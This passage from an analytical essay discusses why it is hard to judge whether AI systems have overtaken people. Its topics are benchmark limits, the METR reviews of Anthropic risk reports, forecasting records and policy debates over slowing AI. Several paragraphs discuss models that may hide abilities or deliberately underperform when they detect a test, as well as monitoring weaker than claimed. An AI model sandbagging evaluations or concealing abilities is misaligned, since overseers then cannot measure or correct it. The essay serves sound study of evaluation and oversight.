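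The difficulty of telling who is ahead varies from task to task. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can compare surgeons by how many of their patients survive. Researchers can rate chess programs far above any human by having them play one another, and they can time computer programs to see which is faster. These methods need a clear result that arrives soon. If a machine proposes a pension reform whose effects will take 40 years to appear, experts can only judge the proposal itself, and they may reject a good one because they don't understand it or accept a bad one because it is persuasive.

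Even a test that machines have not outgrown may be a poor guide to how well they do real work. Kwa and colleagues began from the problem that nobody was sure what benchmark scores meant in practice. Mythos 5 beat earlier models on software tasks, but on a more open-ended research task METR saw it misjudge which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. An employer who looked only at the software results would have overestimated its research ability.

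Test scores also do not show how far ahead anyone is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with temperature. A one-degree rise is the same size anywhere on the Celsius scale, but no measure of AI ability has a unit like this. A rise from 80 to 85 per cent on a test might be a small improvement or a very large one. So researchers could correctly conclude that machines had overtaken people at some kind of work and still not know whether to expect slightly better results or a transformation.

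A low score can also mislead because the machine may be hiding what it can do. A student who wants to avoid extra work may deliberately do badly on a placement test, and a model that can tell it is being tested might do the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one.

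Some of the uncertainty comes from secrecy. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic gave METR much more access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together, so more openness would not have settled the matter.

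*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Faster progress makes measurement harder because it leaves less time to build a new test before models outgrow the old one. People may therefore be least able to tell who is ahead when the lead is changing.

### A safety judgement that depends on ability

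A machine might be safe because it cannot do serious harm, because it does not aim to, or because people would catch it in time. If people are clearly ahead, the first reason may be enough, whatever the machine's aims. But they can't conclude from this that a more capable machine would also be safe.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. It based this conclusion on claims that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment.

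Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

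The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but the disagreement about reasons matters because the reasons determine how long the judgement will last. A machine that is safe because of its aims might remain safe as it improves, but one that is safe only because it lacks some ability will stop being safe when it gains that ability. Anyone applying METR's conclusion to a later model has to reassess what that model can do.

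METR reasoned similarly about an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of later evidence that the model lacked the necessary abilities, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

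METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but now found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model crosses it, and here Anthropic and METR reached different conclusions about largely the same models.

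### The record of forecasts

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues carried out the best known of the large surveys asking AI researchers when machines will overtake people. The median answer of the 2,778 researchers was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, as Rendall and colleagues report. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but the median answer for occupations was 2116.

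The answers to two versions of nearly the same question differed by 69 years, which suggests that many participants had no settled view of when machines would be ahead. The word "occupation" may have made them think of people's reluctance to replace judges and nurses, although the question was only about what would be possible. Rost notes that the median date in an earlier survey also varied with the framing of the question, from the mid-2050s to the late 2060s. The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest, since they came before the models that reason at length, and Rendall and colleagues write that estimates have since fallen quickly, with many people expecting human-level AI within a decade.

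Tournaments are a better check on forecasters because their questions are settled soon enough to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, about several AI milestones, including whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent on average and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks, so the superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently did not transfer well to AI. The Olympiad result alone would prove little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

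Some forecasts err in the other direction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who expected superintelligence as early as 2026. It also quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. It is hard to say whether this has already come true. Machines have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, as a country of geniuses might, but they still have weaknesses that no such country would have. Forecasts of when machines will overtake humans are harder to score than forecasts of whether a machine will win a medal, because people must first agree on who is ahead.

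Most current models of AI timelines extrapolate a trend rather than rely on opinions. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which produces one such model, the AI Futures Model, has described METR's time horizons as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Roughly speaking, these models extend the trend until AI can do most of the work of AI research, then estimate how much faster progress would then become. METR's progress report mentions a simplified model of this kind by a METR researcher.

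The results depend on how fast the horizon grows and on how long it must be before machines can replace researchers. Suppose the best model can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible thresholds if the horizon doubles roughly every 131 days, as it has since 2023, or every seven months, as Kwa and colleagues originally estimated.

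| Length of task required | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 14 months | 23 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 30 months | 49 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 44 months | 72 months |

Data on how fast the horizon has been growing can narrow the difference between the columns. Choosing a row is harder. A person who can finish a one-month project alone may not be able to run a laboratory, and nobody has seen a machine replace a whole research team, so nobody has measured what horizon that requires. The time horizon also comes from software tasks, although, as Transformer points out, people often share METR's graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* finds that, if recent trends hold, AI may in under a decade match human researchers at difficult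 projects lasting months.

These models have an advantage over surveys, since a reader who disagrees can change an assumption and see how the date changes. But they mostly forecast when machines will reach a certain level, and don't show whether machines have already passed people at the abilities that matter most. A forecaster needs to know this to decide how far to trust the model.

### Acting without knowing

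People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about who will be ahead. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in *dominance* expect machines to become far more capable than people but to obey whoever builds them, so the first country to succeed could overpower every other. Believers in *extinction* expect equally capable machines but think nobody will be able to control them. Believers in *replacement* expect machines to take over much of people's work without becoming able to overturn the economy or the balance of power. The researchers add that many experts hedge between these views, which is reasonable for anyone unsure which is right.

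Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's abilities should grow slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The laws would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, perhaps with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. He announced the same day that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

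The case for waiting depends on how much people can learn in the meantime. Suppose releasing a machine is worth 10 if people can correct its mistakes and −100 on average if it is too far ahead for them to do so, and there is a one in five chance that it is too far ahead. Releasing it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while never releasing it is worth 0. Testing it for a year first lowers the value of a successful release to 9. With a perfect test, this plan is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the test passes every safe machine but also passes half of the dangerous ones, the plan is worth 7.2 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8. It breaks even if the test passes 36 per cent of the dangerous machines.

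The case for slowing down therefore depends on people being close enough to the machines, at least in the abilities that matter for testing, to recognise a dangerous one. If people are far ahead, the delay wastes time. If machines are already far ahead and able to hide it, a few months of testing might only produce false confidence. Amodei writes that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", which suggests he thinks the world is in the mixed state and moving towards machines being ahead. If he is right, testing is more useful now than it will be later.

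Critics doubt that Anthropic is slowing down by much. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that the company spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and that Anthropic had made many costly choices for safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, one company's delay gives testers little extra time, although it may make it easier for others to follow.

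Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help however AI turns out. They call this approach resilience, and it includes reporting accidents, protecting important computer systems and keeping power spread among many people and organisations. Such policies can be adopted without first working out who is ahead. A hospital that practises working without its computers, for example, will cope better with a power cut or a cyberattack, whether the attacker is a superhuman machine, a teenager or a foreign army.

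Resilience still depends partly on who is ahead, because it works by limiting damage and recovering from it. Defenders need time to notice an attack and the ability to understand it. They probably have both if humans are ahead, and often in the mixed state, especially with good AI tools. A machine far ahead of its opponents might find a weakness that nobody had thought to protect, or do irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a machine is unlikely. Someone who thinks it fairly likely could support all their measures and still consider them insufficient.

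Others would press on because delay does harm. If a new drug would save 100,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would lead to about 11,500 deaths. Amodei takes this harm seriously too, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument for speed is strongest if humans will stay ahead of machines, or at least remain able to correct them, because people could then repair mistakes. It could also hold if machines moved ahead but had good aims. Otherwise, the benefits of arriving a few weeks earlier have to be weighed against the chance of a lasting mistake.

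Some supporters of faster AI development care more about which country is ahead. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. This assumes that the winner could control what it built. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one side could win, that the winner might not be the United States, and that both sides could lose control of the machines. They think the United States should prioritise safety, on its own and with other countries, partly because China does not yet seem determined to race.

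Governments would also find it hard to tell which of them was ahead. Satellites can photograph missiles and aircraft, but nobody can count a country's AI abilities that way, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of those abilities as imprecise and often wrong. One government might have secretly broken into the other's computers before a crisis began. Two countries could then go to war, each believing that it had the better machines and a good chance of winning.
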